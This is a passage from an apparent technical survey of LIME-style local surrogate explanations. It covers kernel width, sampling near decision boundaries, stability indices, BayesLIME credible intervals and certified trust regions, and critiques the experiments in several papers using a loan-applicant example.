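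OptiLIME also assumes that, apart from noise, R² falls as the kernel widens. This held for a polynomial with one input, where many perturbations land near the instance, but Gaudel and colleagues' results on the wine data show that it can fail with more columns and a ridge penalty. When someone searches for the width that makes R² equal 0.9, the finding is the width, which shows how far from the instance a linear explanation remains acceptable. The 0.9 is not a finding, because it was chosen in advance.

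Kopper recommends the opposite, using the narrowest kernel that still gives stable weights. In one simulation, a feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and 0 above it. LIME recovered the right slope at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Below 0.1 the weights varied wildly, and above 0.7 they drifted towards the average slope of 2.5. As the simulated model became more complicated, the range of good widths shrank.

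On real data there may be no good range of widths. Kopper trained a random forest to predict daily bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., and ran LIME repeatedly at widths from almost 0 to 20, with three features per explanation. For one day, the same three features (temperature, wind speed and weather) were the most influential at widths between 0.5 and 1. For several other days, the list of features was unstable at small widths and, once it stabilised, matched the list for the whole dataset. Neither rule can help with those days, because no explanation of this kind is both local and stable.

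### Sampling around the decision boundary

A neighbourhood can be centred on a point other than the instance. Laugel and colleagues proposed a method called Local Surrogate, which searches outwards from the instance for the nearest point that the model puts in a different class. It then draws its perturbations evenly from a ball around that point, so the surrogate is fitted to examples from both sides of the boundary. Its average AUC was 0.85 on credit-card defaults and 0.98 on tennis matches, compared with 0.70 and 0.83 for LIME with a narrowed kernel.

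This would help the applicant who owes $21,000, because the ball would be centred near $20,000 and the surrogate would show that debt matters. She still could not learn from it how much each $1,000 matters, because the slope of a line fitted across a step depends on the width of the ball. The method also needs a boundary, so it applies to a model that predicts a number, such as a house price, only if someone supplies a threshold.

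*ABLE* develops the same idea. It takes 150 points near the instance. For each, it searches for a minimal change that makes the model switch class, and then for another that makes it switch back. This gives a pair of points on either side of the boundary. *ABLE* then trains a logistic regression on all the pairs and uses it as the surrogate. In experiments on six tabular datasets and three kinds of neural network, R² averaged between 0.83 and 0.91, depending on the search method, compared with 0.50 for LIME.

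The size of that gap is misleading because the two R² values come from different samples. ABLE's comes from points at most 0.2 from the instance, measured on standardised columns, while LIME's comes from its own sample, which is far more spread out. Three of ABLE's four search methods also need the model's gradients, which an outsider cannot see. The one that uses only the model's outputs had the lowest average, 0.83.

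Increasing ABLE's neighbourhood radius from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890. Reducing the number of points from 150 to 50 at the smallest radius lowered it to 0.840. Over these ranges, the number of points affected R² more than the radius did.

This neighbourhood also has an unusual shape. The software draws random noise for every column and, if the resulting point is further from the instance than the radius, moves it back to exactly that distance. With six or more columns and a radius of 0.2, practically every point has to be moved back, so the test points lie on the surface of a sphere around the instance. The reported R² therefore describes the fit on that surface and almost nowhere inside it.

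### Perturbations unlike any real input

LIME often tests a model on inputs that would never occur. *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (2021) gives the example of a film recommender. To explain why the recommender suggests *The Matrix* to someone, LIME might create a record in which *The Matrix* is a Western. The model was not trained on such records, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

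A high score on unrealistic perturbations can hide a poor fit on real inputs. Suppose only one perturbation in 20 resembles a file someone could submit, and the surrogate is off by 0.30 on those and exact on the rest. Its RMSE is 0.067 over all the perturbations but 0.30 over the realistic ones.

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested how much LIME's perturbations differ from real data. They used 717 newsgroup posts and a model that classifies them as about atheism or Christianity. For each post, they compared LIME's perturbations with the most similar posts in the training data, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. With 20 or more texts in each sample, the test rejected a shared distribution for all 717 posts. The model's outputs on the two samples also differed for 515 posts with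 samples of 20, and for all 717 with samples of 200. Results for ImageNet images were similar.

The difference the test found is unsurprising, since deleting random words from a post does not produce another post that someone would write. The more important finding, that a larger difference from real data went with lower fidelity, is weaker because it held only in some cases. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström conclude that random perturbation is not a reliable way to generate data for LIME and suggest sampling from similar training examples instead.

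The film study's method, LIME-RS, uses only real records, but it draws popular items more often, so its sample can reflect general tastes more than the case being explained. Nobody can write down the distribution of realistic images, so *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers* (2022) instead uses measures of how similar two images look to people. This made the explanations of similar images more consistent, but not necessarily more faithful.

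*MASALA*, by Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, sets the size of the neighbourhood from the data. It divides each column's values into ranges where the model's output follows roughly a straight line. An instance's neighbourhood is all the real records that share its range in every column, and MASALA fits a linear regression to the model's outputs for those records. The ranges can be wide for one instance and narrow for another. Because the method involves no randomness, repeated runs give identical explanations.

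They compared it with LIME and with CHILLI, an earlier method that follows the distribution of the training data near the instance. One model predicted how much longer aircraft engines would last, and the other predicted the air temperature at Heathrow. These are the average errors, with the consistency of repeated explanations (1 is perfect) in brackets:

| Method | Engine life | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
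| LIME, width 0.1 | 70.84 (0.84) | 0.0 (0.54) |
| LIME, width 1 | 66.95 (0.73) | 4.66 (0.94) |
| CHILLI, width 0.1 | 66.28 (0.96) | 0.75 (0.97) |
| CHILLI, width 1 | 60.53 (0.89) | 1.09 (0.97) |
| MASALA | 35.94 (1.00) | 0.50 (1.00) |

MASALA has by far the smallest error on the engine data, and the best width for CHILLI varied between engine records. The error in this table is the gap between the model and the surrogate at the instance alone. Anwar and colleagues chose this measure because they distrust scores on unrealistic perturbations, but it doesn't measure how well the surrogate fits nearby. On the temperature data, LIME with a width of 0.1 matches the model exactly at the instance, yet its explanations change so much between runs that their slopes cannot all be right.

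Using real records can also leave some instances with very few neighbours. The engine data have almost 46,000 records and 24 columns, and dividing each column into only three ranges would give about 280 billion possible combinations. Correlations between columns make this shortage less severe, but they also make it harder to tell from a regression which column the model uses.

For some questions, a slightly unrealistic perturbation is the right one. Our applicant wants to know what happens if she clears her debt and changes nothing else, and there may be no past applicant with that profile. A bank could fit the explanation to such controlled changes, then score it separately on new changes and on real applicants similar to her. If it scored much worse on the real applicants, the bank could still use it to answer her question about debt, but should not use it to describe the model's outputs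 for people like her.

### What a fidelity figure has to specify

The experiments above all report fidelity, but they fit and test their surrogates in different places:

| Work | Surrogate fitted on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laugel and colleagues | A ball around the nearest boundary point | A ball around the instance | AUC |
| Gaudel and colleagues | Noise at the scale of the width | The same kind of noise | R² |
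| Visani and colleagues | LIME's weighted perturbations | LIME's weighted perturbations | R² |
| *ABLE* | Pairs of points across the boundary | Points 0.2 from the instance | R² |
| Anwar and colleagues | Real records in the same ranges | The instance alone | Absolute error |

To interpret such a figure, a reader needs to know the sampling distribution, including whether the columns vary independently and whether the points are real records. The reader also needs to know how many test points there are, whether the surrogate was fitted to them, and whether the figure is for one instance or an average over many. Nanduri and colleagues, for example, average LIME's R² over all their test cases, although they also find that explanations from their neural network vary more for buildings near the boundary between two types.

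Studies have to state the distance and the kernel width together, because the same width can produce different weights. With a width of 0.3, a perturbation at a distance of 1 gets a weight of 0.000015 under the formula in the original LIME paper, 0.004 under the one in the Python package, and 0.036 under the one in *OptiLIME*. The default width also differs between the Python and R versions of LIME. According to Kopper, choosing Gower distance in the 2019 R version switched the kernel off, so changing the width had no effect.

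Shrestha and colleagues come closest to specifying the neighbourhood fully, since they state the radius, the kernel and the number of fresh points. A bank could give an applicant the same details in plain language by telling her which columns it varied, how far, and in what combinations.

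## Repeated runs and intervals around feature weights

The bank can measure LIME's sampling error by running LIME many times on the same applicant and comparing the explanations. It can also estimate this error from one run by treating the surrogate as a statistical model whose weights are uncertain. Neither approach corrects approximation error, so an explanation can be almost perfectly repeatable and still understate the effect of clearing our applicant's debt by half.

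### A hundred runs on one instance

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) counted how often LIME selected each feature when they ran it repeatedly on the same instance. Their first test used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divides the data into six regions using the first three features, and within each region three known features determine the label. They trained a random forest on the data, took one point from each region, ran LIME 100 times on each point and recorded the top three features from each run. They then repeated the test with gradient boosting, which also combines many trees.

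Different runs selected different features, which is sampling error. But LIME also made a mistake that it repeated from run to run. In three of the six regions especially, it mostly chose the features that divide the data into regions, not those that matter inside the region. Someone who didn't know the right answer would have seen the same features come up again and again and taken this as a good sign. For one point, cutting the spread of the perturbations to a tenth recovered the right features for the random forest, though with gradient boosting one of the wrong features still appeared. (The labelling rule as printed gives every point the same label, since no input or coefficient is negative, so the paper presumably leaves out a threshold.)

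The second test used newsgroup posts and a naive Bayes classifier, a simple word-counting model, that sorts posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME picked "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs. For another, only one of the frequently selected words related to the topic. Zhang and colleagues treat this difference between posts as a separate source of uncertainty, because a user who sees only the first explanation will trust the classifier more than one who sees only the second. The explanation may not be at fault, though. If the classifier relies on irrelevant words for the second post, LIME should list them.

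The last test concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the tool, so they trained a random forest to imitate its published risk labels. They then ran LIME 50 times on each of two people whom COMPAS rated high risk. LIME consistently selected the same five features for both people (juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age). Zhang and colleagues call these explanations trustworthy, which is too generous because they did not measure how well the surrogates fitted the forest, and their test on artificial data had shown that LIME can be consistent and wrong. The result also describes their forest, which may not use race in the way COMPAS does.

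Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, ran a similar test on breast-cancer data, with a random forest of 500 trees and 1,000 perturbations per run. They ran LIME 100 times on one patient, asking for five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order varied. (Their S-LIME method is unrelated to the s-LIME of Gaudel and colleagues.)

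A selection frequency is an estimate. If a feature appears in 80% of 100 runs, the standard error is 4 percentage points. With ten runs it is 13 points, which is enough to distinguish a feature selected nearly always from one selected half the time, but not to detect much smaller differences.

### Indices of stability

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) summarizes a set of repeated runs with two numbers between 0 and 100. The first, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), measures how consistently the runs choose the same features. It is the percentage of features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose two runs on our applicant's file return debt and job, and a third returns debt and income. The pairs share 100%, 50% and 50% of their features, so the VSI is 67.

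The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures how consistent the weights are across repeated runs. Each run gives every selected feature a weight and a 95% confidence interval. For each feature, the CSI takes the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages these shares over the features. (The printed formula tests whether the union of two intervals is empty, which can never happen, so it should use the intersection.) Visani and colleagues use overlap instead of a standard test of equality because LIME's ridge penalty biases the weights by an amount that differs from run to run.

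Visani and colleagues applied the indices to a model that predicts loan defaults from 20 features, trained on about 39,000 loans from Italian lenders. With ten runs and seven features per explanation, one choice of settings gave high scores on both indices, while a poor choice of kernel width and penalty gave a different explanation on almost every run. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, fast enough for a bank to do routinely. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses the same indices to compare versions of LIME, and Visani and colleagues use them in OptiLIME to choose the kernel width.

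Both indices are easy to misread. Picking seven features out of 20 at random would give an average VSI of 35, and the VSI is always 100 if the explanation includes every feature. Only large disagreements lower the CSI, because when two runs estimate the same weight with equal precision, their 95% intervals overlap more than 99% of the time. Wide intervals don't lower the CSI. If one run gives debt a weight of 0.10 and another gives it 0.20, both with a standard error of 0.04, the intervals overlap and the CSI counts the weights as stable. A bank that draws very few perturbations can therefore get a high CSI for explanations that an applicant would find quite different.

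Nanduri and colleagues use a stricter score for their building-energy models. They run LIME ten times, average the weights, and measure how far each run's list of weights lies from the average, as a fraction of the average's length. The stability is one minus the mean of these fractions. A high score doesn't show that the surrogate has found a linear approximation that works well, although they interpret it that way. With 5,000 perturbations spread evenly over the four combinations of debt and time in the job, the loan surrogate scores about 0.99, yet its weight on debt is half the effect that matters to the applicant. Visani and colleagues warn that runs which agree with each other may still not be close to the model.

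### An interval from a single run

Repeating LIME multiplies the number of queries to the black-box model. BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2021, estimates the variation from one run instead. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, set out its formulas. The method assumes that

f(z) = φ · z′ + ε, with ε ~ Normal(0, σ² / πₓ(z))

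Here φ is the list of feature weights, and ε is what the weights don't explain. The variance of ε is σ² for a perturbation identical to the instance. Perturbations further from the instance have a smaller πₓ(z), so the model allows larger errors for them.

In BayesLIME, ε is the part of f that a linear surrogate cannot fit, treated as if it were random. In ordinary regression, ε is measurement noise, but the bank's model has none because it always gives the same loan file the same score.

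Before seeing any outputs, the method assumes that each weight is probably near zero, with a variance of σ². This assumption is called the prior. After N perturbations, it updates the prior to a posterior distribution:

φ ~ Normal(φ̂, σ²V), where V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀΠy

Z is a table with one row per perturbation, Π holds the proximity weights, y holds the model's outputs, and I, the identity matrix, comes from the prior. The central estimate φ̂ is the same as LIME's when LIME uses a ridge penalty of 1, so BayesLIME doesn't change the explanation. It adds a range to each line. The variance σ² is unknown too, and the method estimates it from the squared gaps between f and the surrogate, multiplied by the proximity weights and averaged over the N perturbations. For more than a hundred or so perturbations, the 95% credible interval for feature j is very nearly

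φ̂ⱼ ± 1.96 · σ̂ · √Vⱼⱼ

BayesLIME reports how well the surrogate fits separately from the intervals around the feature weights. It measures fit by the posterior probability density of the error at zero, which is higher when errors cluster more tightly around zero. With many perturbations, this density is close to 0.4/σ̂, or about 5.3 for the loan surrogate, where σ̂ is 0.075. An applicant could not use that figure, so it is better to report the RMSE, which gives the same information in units she already knows. Slack and colleagues were still right to separate fit from the intervals, because the two behave differently as N grows.

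BayesSHAP applies the same regression with KernelSHAP's sample weights, which gives an interval around each Shapley value.

### Whether the intervals cover what they should

A 95% interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Across the datasets that Slack and colleagues tested, BayesLIME's intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time, and BayesSHAP's between 87.9% and 98.4%. At 87.9%, the intervals miss the true value more than twice as often as they should, but the results are good overall.

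The "true value" in this test is the weight from a linear fit to 10,000 perturbations, so the test shows that an interval from a small sample predicts what LIME would return with a very large one. It cannot show that the large-sample weight describes the model, because approximation error affects both fits, and even a surrogate with an R² near zero could pass.

The intervals also depend on the assumption that the surrogate's errors shrink near the instance, but Laugel and colleagues found that LIME can be least accurate there. The assumption hardly matters under the package's default kernel because the proximity weights are all similar. At a kernel width of 1, with ten columns and errors that are equally large everywhere, a nominal 95% interval would cover the large-sample weight only about 83% of the time, and would need to be about 40% wider to reach 95%.

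Narrower kernels can make the interval meaningless. In the earlier example, a kernel width of 0.5 left 5,000 perturbations with almost no combined weight, and LIME estimated the effect of a debt at about 0.01 instead of 0.30. BayesLIME's formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.007 to 0.010 around that estimate. The formula estimates σ² by dividing the weighted errors by 5,000, as if every perturbation had full weight, which makes σ² very small. Because the prior's spread is tied to σ, the prior then concentrates tightly around a feature weight of zero. The interval is therefore narrowest when LIME has almost no information. Checking the total proximity weight first would catch this.

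Slack and colleagues also hid the parts of handwritten digits that an explanation ranked as most important and asked 31 people to name the digits. People got 30.7% wrong when BayesLIME had chosen the parts and 25.7% wrong when LIME had. A higher error rate is better here because it suggests that the explanation found the parts that matter. But these are the parts that matter to a person reading a digit, and a neural network may rely on others. The participants also never saw an interval, so the study doesn't show whether people understand credible intervals or use them well.

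### How many more perturbations to draw

BayesLIME can estimate in advance how many perturbations a given precision will take. The user draws S perturbations to start with, measures s² (the average squared error, with the proximity weights) and π̄ (the average proximity), and chooses a width W. At 95% confidence, the number still to draw is

4s² / ( π̄ · (W / 1.96)² ) − S

Suppose s² is 0.02, π̄ is 0.5 and S is 200. For W = 0.02, the first term is about 1,540, so the user needs about 1,340 more. For W = 0.01, it is about 6,150, so the user needs about 5,950 more.

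When each feature is present in half the perturbations, as with words or image patches, W is the half-width of the interval, though it is easy to mistake for the full width. The variance of a weight is then about 4s² / (π̄N). With 1,540 perturbations, the standard error is 0.0102, so the interval runs 0.02 either side of the estimate and is 0.04 wide. A full width of 0.02 requires the second figure, 5,950. For numeric features scaled to a variance of 1, however, W is the full width. For LIME's default table features, which match the applicant's range in only about a quarter of perturbations, the half-width is about 13% larger than W.

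The formula becomes simpler, and more revealing, in terms of the RMSE, which equals √(s²/π̄). For features that are present half the time,

half-width = 3.92 · RMSE / √N

In the example, the RMSE is √(0.02/0.5) = 0.20, which is a poor fit for a probability. Yet after 6,150 queries, the user has an interval of ±0.01 around every weight, which looks very precise.

### Narrow intervals around a badly fitting surrogate

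More perturbations narrow the interval and leave approximation error where it was. The surrogate for our applicant shows this clearly. Fitted to all four combinations of debt and time in the job, it puts a weight of 0.15 on debt, half the real effect of 0.30. Centring each interval on 0.15, the formula gives:

| Perturbations | 95% interval for the weight on debt | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.129 to 0.171 | 0.075 |
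| 800 | 0.140 to 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 5,000 | 0.146 to 0.154 | 0.075 |
| 50,000 | 0.149 to 0.151 | 0.075 |

None of these intervals contains 0.30, and collecting more data makes the explanation look more certain without bringing it any closer to that value. The intervals correctly estimate the weight LIME would converge to, which is 0.15, but the applicant asked what happens if she pays off her debt.

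Bad fit does widen the interval when N is fixed, because the half-width is proportional to the RMSE. A reader who knows N can therefore estimate the RMSE from the interval. For the third row, 0.004 × √5,000 / 3.92 gives about 0.07, close to the real figure. If the bank reports the interval without the number of perturbations, the reader cannot tell a surrogate that fits well from one that fits badly but had a large sample. Printing the RMSE next to the interval would be simpler.

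Even with a small RMSE, the interval applies only to the neighbourhood that was sampled. Under the package's default sampling, where the weight on debt is 0.08, a large sample would give an interval that overlaps none of those in the table.

### Choosing perturbations that narrow the interval faster

When queries to the black-box model are slow or cost money, it helps to choose them well. BayesLIME can generate a pool of candidates and query those where the surrogate's prediction is most uncertain. Chugh and colleagues point out that this rule ignores how close a candidate is to the instance. Their own method, EAGLE, starts with ten random perturbations and then repeatedly queries the candidates with the largest values of

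πₓ(z) · z′ᵀVz′

The first factor keeps the queries local. The second is large when a candidate combines features in a way that earlier queries have not covered. Under the assumed model, a single query chosen this way provably gives the greatest expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights.

They compared nine methods by running each one repeatedly on 50 instances per dataset, with 500 queries per explanation. The score is the Jaccard similarity of the top five features, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists that differ in one feature out of five score 0.67. Some of the results are:

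| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult Income | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.772 | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.704 |
| BayesLIME | 0.770 | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| GLIME | 0.635 | 0.546 | 0.559 | 0.920 |
| Tilia (uses trees) | 0.834 | 0.721 | 0.783 | 0.734 |
| EAGLE | 0.802 | 0.775 | 0.822 | 0.825 |

On the three tabular datasets, BayesLIME is no more stable than LIME. It shows how much the weights vary but barely reduces the variation. EAGLE is clearly more stable, though less stable than Tilia on COMPAS and *GLIME*'s method on ImageNet. The scores for DLIME, another of the nine methods, suggest caution about the whole comparison. DLIME replaces random sampling with clusters of training records, so repeated runs should agree exactly, but Chugh and colleagues report scores between 0.12 and 0.41. Perhaps their runs differed in something besides the perturbations.

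EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reach the precision that BayesLIME reached with 500. At 500 queries, EAGLE's precision was about 1.5 times as high, which would make the intervals about 18% narrower if the errors were the same size. That gain is useful when each query takes a lot of time or money. Otherwise, plain LIME with more perturbations is faster. On COMPAS, an explanation from 500 perturbations took LIME 0.11 seconds, EAGLE 8.2 seconds and BayesLIME 14.6 seconds.

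None of this improves the fit. V depends only on where the queries are, not on the black-box model's outputs, so EAGLE would choose the same queries for any model, given the same candidates. The same is true of BayesLIME, because the model's outputs scale its uncertainty by the same factor at every candidate. Neither method can therefore target the parts of the neighbourhood where the surrogate fits badly. Choosing perturbations also changes the mix of points used to fit the surrogate, which can change the values the weights converge to when the model is non-linear.

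Chugh and colleagues list approximation error as a source of uncertainty, separately from the finite number of perturbations, but their guarantee excludes it by assuming that f is a linear function plus independent noise. Under that assumption, they prove that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the number of features and to the inverse square of the tolerated error. A deterministic linear model would have no noise, and a few queries would be enough to recover its weights exactly. For the non-linear models that people want explained, the "true" weights in the theorem do not exist.

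### Checking the order of the features

Many users ignore the weights and read only the order, so some methods attach a probability to the ranking. Zhou and colleagues build a test into LIME's feature selection. At each step, Lasso adds the feature most correlated with whatever the surrogate has not yet explained. Their test asks whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up if LIME drew new perturbations. If the gap between the two correlations is too small, the method increases the sample from n to

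n′ = n · (Z_required / Z_observed)²

and starts again. Z is the gap divided by its standard error. If 1,000 perturbations give a Z of 1.0 and the user requires 1.645, the next attempt uses about 2,700.

This method works only if one feature truly matters more than the other. When two features matter equally, no sample is large enough to rank them, so the method stops at a limit the user sets. The film-review model had this problem because three words tied for third place.

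Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test rankings that have already been computed. Their procedure uses each feature's estimated importance and variance to test whether the top feature is significantly more important than all the others, then repeats the test for the second feature and so on, stopping at the first failure. When the second feature is the hardest to distinguish from the first, the test at 95% confidence requires the gap between their scores to exceed 1.96 standard errors. The procedure also applies to SHAP, since most software estimates Shapley values by random sampling.

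They tested the procedure on neural networks trained on five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. The rate of wrong verdicts never exceeded the permitted level, but the procedure could verify little. On the German Credit data, at 95% confidence, for more than a quarter of the inputs it could not confirm even the most important feature. When they allowed a 20% error rate, the median number of confirmed ranks was two.

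Goldwasser and Hooker also developed versions that keep sampling until the top K features pass. Their LIME version adapts Zhou and colleagues' method. With a permitted error rate of 10%, its top two features were wrong in at most 6% of runs for any input. It did not reach a verified ranking of the top five features on two of the five datasets.

A test is sometimes right not to confirm a ranking. Our applicant's debt and job have equal Shapley values, so if the bank's software lists the debt first, sampling noise decided the order. Like a narrow interval, a confirmed ranking can still be wrong. It means only that unlimited sampling would give the same order, and LIME often put the wrong features at the top in the artificial data of Zhang and colleagues.

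### Uncertainty that the intervals leave out

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that LIME explains a single predicted number without accounting for the uncertainty in that number. Suppose the bank has seen very few applicants like ours, and a sensible range for her chance of repaying is 0.25 to 0.55. BayesLIME would still explain the figure of 0.40, and could put very narrow intervals around the feature weights. A user could easily mistake those narrow intervals for confidence in the prediction.

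An alternative, LOCO (leave one covariate out), retrains the model without one column and measures how much worse the predictions become. According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), LOCO can provide confidence intervals without restrictive assumptions about the distribution of the data, and it avoids the risk of a misfitting surrogate because it doesn't use one. But it requires the training data and permission to retrain, which an outsider does not have. It also doesn't measure how much the current model relies on a column. If debt and missed payments carry much the same information, removing debt may hardly affect accuracy, even though the bank's current model relies heavily on debt.

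Explanations can also vary because of training. *But Are You Sure?*, a paper on uncertainty in explainable AI, describes how models that perform about equally well on the same data can give different explanations. A credible interval is calculated for one fixed f, so it does not include this variation. If the bank retrains its model every month, the narrow intervals it sends our applicant in March and April for the effect of her debt might not overlap, even though the two models predict repayment equally well.

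## Regions in which an explanation is guaranteed to hold

R² and RMSE average the error over a neighbourhood chosen in advance. Some methods instead let the user set the largest acceptable error, then search for the largest region around the instance in which the surrogate's error stays within that limit, called a certified region. The guarantee is usually probabilistic, because software that can only query the black-box model can't check every point.

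The edge of the region can be more useful than the fit inside it. For the applicant who owes $21,000, when the bank's cut-off is $20,000, a flat surrogate fits exactly but hides the effect of her debt. A certified region would end at $20,000, so she would see that the explanation no longer holds if her debt falls by $1,000.

### Searching for the largest cube

Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, define fidelity at a single point as

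1 − |f(z) − g(z)|

Ecertify takes a threshold θ and looks for the largest half-width w such that fidelity is at least θ everywhere in a cube extending w on either side of the instance in every column. The surrogate's error within that cube is therefore at most 1 − θ, or 0.25 at the paper's main setting of θ = 0.75.

The search doubles the half-width until a query fails, then tries the midpoint between the last half-width that passed and the distance to the failure. Suppose only the applicant's debt varies, and the search starts with $500 either side of $21,000. Every query passes at $500 and again at $1,000. At $2,000, a file with a debt of $19,300 fails because the model gives it 0.70 and the surrogate gives it 0.40. That file is $1,700 from the applicant's, so the search next tries $1,350. After a few more steps it settles close to $1,000. At each step, Ecertify queries only the part of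 the cube outside the last cube that passed.

Ecertify has three strategies for spending its Q queries on each cube:

- The uniform strategy scatters them evenly.
- The incremental strategy picks random centres and queries a cluster of points around each. With 1,000 queries, it uses two centres with 50 points each, then four with 25, and so on.
- The adaptive strategy also starts from random centres, but it repeatedly drops the half whose worst point has the higher fidelity and queries more around the rest.

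The adaptive strategy makes sense if fidelity declines gradually towards a violation, because a low score then suggests that a lower one is near. If the model has a single sharp step, there is no gradual decline to guide the search.

### A test with a known answer

To check the method, Dhurandhar and colleagues built a model for which the right half-width is easy to work out. Near the instance, which is at zero, the model adds up its d inputs with a slope of 1 each. The surrogate uses a slope of 0.75. The gap between them is

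|f(z) − g(z)| = 0.25 · |z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d|

The error is largest at the two corners of the cube where every input is w or every input is −w, and there it equals 0.25 · d · w. It stays at or below 0.25 only if w ≤ 1/d. The region shrinks as inputs are added because the small errors from each input add up at those corners.

These are some of the half-widths that Dhurandhar and colleagues report, averaged over ten runs. ZO⁺ is a general optimisation toolbox that they adapted for comparison.

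| Inputs | True half-width | Queries per cube | Uniform | Incremental | Adaptive | ZO⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.142 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |

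A certificate is false if its half-width is too large, whereas a half-width that is too small only leaves out part of the valid region. With ten queries and ten inputs, ZO⁺ certifies a cube three times too wide, and the surrogate is off by 0.75 at the cube's corners. With 1,000 inputs, the cube is 37 times too wide. The adaptive strategy's average of 0.142 has a standard error of 0.12, which suggests that one or two runs returned values that were far too large. With ten inputs and 10,000 queries, the uniform strategy's average matches the true value of 0.1, but its standard error is 0.016, so some runs almost certainly exceeded 0.1 and gave false certificates.

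The sampling can't account for the close match in high dimensions, because violations occur only near two corners of the cube, and uniform queries are less likely to land there as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, a cube twice as wide as it should be has violations in 0.5% of its volume, and 1,000 uniform queries will nearly always find at least one. With 100 inputs, the share is below one in 10¹⁵, and 10,000 queries will almost certainly find none.

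The more likely cause is the rule for shrinking the cube. A failing point only proves that a cube reaching its largest coordinate is too wide, but Ecertify cuts the cube back further, to the point's smallest coordinate beyond the last half-width that passed. If the search starts with a half-width of 1, the smallest of d random coordinates averages 1/(d + 1), which happens to be almost exactly the true half-width, 1/d. When Dhurandhar and colleagues used the mean or the largest coordinate instead, the half-widths came out too large in high dimensions. Their other two tests set the slope and threshold both to 0.9 or both to 0.5. The true half-width is again 1/d, so these tests don't show whether the shrinking rule is the cause. A slope of 0.95 with a threshold of 0.75 would be a better test, since the true half-width would be 5/d.

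### What a run of passing queries proves

Suppose a share F of a region violates the threshold. The chance that Q uniform queries find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − F)^Q ≥ 1 − e^(−QF)

If F is 0.1%, the chance of finding a violation is 63% with 1,000 queries and 99.995% with 10,000. If F is one in a million, the chance with 10,000 queries is only 1%.

The paper's guarantee has the same form, with F as the share of points whose fidelity is within a small margin of the lowest in the region. This share is unknown, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it by smoothing the sampled fidelities into a density. For the test case with 100 inputs, they report a probability of 1.000 that 1,000 uniform queries come within 0.01 of the lowest fidelity. This can't be right, because a point in the correct cube comes that close only if its inputs add up to at least 0.96 or at most −0.96, and their sum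 has a standard deviation of 0.06. The chance that any of the 1,000 queries does so is less than one in 10⁵⁰. The paper also gives a cruder bound from extreme value theory, the statistics of minima and maxima. This bound puts the probability at 0.08, which is still too high but low enough not to give false reassurance.

We can draw a weaker conclusion without knowing F. If 10,000 queries drawn uniformly from a region all meet the threshold, then with 95% confidence at most 0.03% of the region violates it. This holds for a single region fixed in advance, but a search that tests many regions needs a stricter test for each.

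Ruling out missed violations requires knowledge of the model. If f never changes by more than l per unit of distance, and the surrogate is exact at the instance, then the surrogate's error at distance D is at most D · (l + ‖a‖), where ‖a‖ is the norm of its weight vector. The error therefore stays at or below 1 − θ everywhere within (1 − θ)/(l + ‖a‖) of the instance, and no queries are needed to confirm it. In the test case, this cautious bound guarantees a half-width of 1/(7d), a seventh of the true one. Like the curvature bound, it doesn't work for models with steps.

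### LIME and SHAP on real data

Dhurandhar and colleagues then certified LIME and KernelSHAP explanations for five typical instances from each of four datasets. HELOC (home-equity credit records with 23 features) and Arrhythmia (medical data with 195 features) are tabular, while CIFAR10 and ImageNet contain images. The black-box models were boosted trees for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

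The strategies mostly converged on similar half-widths, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all use the same shrinking rule. All three ran much faster than ZO⁺. Uniform sampling did best on HELOC and Arrhythmia, incremental sampling on CIFAR10, and adaptive sampling on ImageNet.

LIME's regions were typically much larger than SHAP's. In one HELOC case, for example, LIME's fidelity at the instance was 0.87, and its explanation relied on the average age of the person's accounts and the number in good standing. SHAP matched the model exactly at the instance and relied mainly on an external risk score, but its explanation held over a smaller region. In another HELOC case, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at the instance, so only SHAP got a region.

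We can learn little from the image comparison about LIME as people normally use it. LIME was so slow on images that the experiment used only 100 perturbations per explanation on CIFAR10 and 10 on ImageNet. An explanation fitted to ten perturbations will contain a lot of sampling error, whatever the size of its region.

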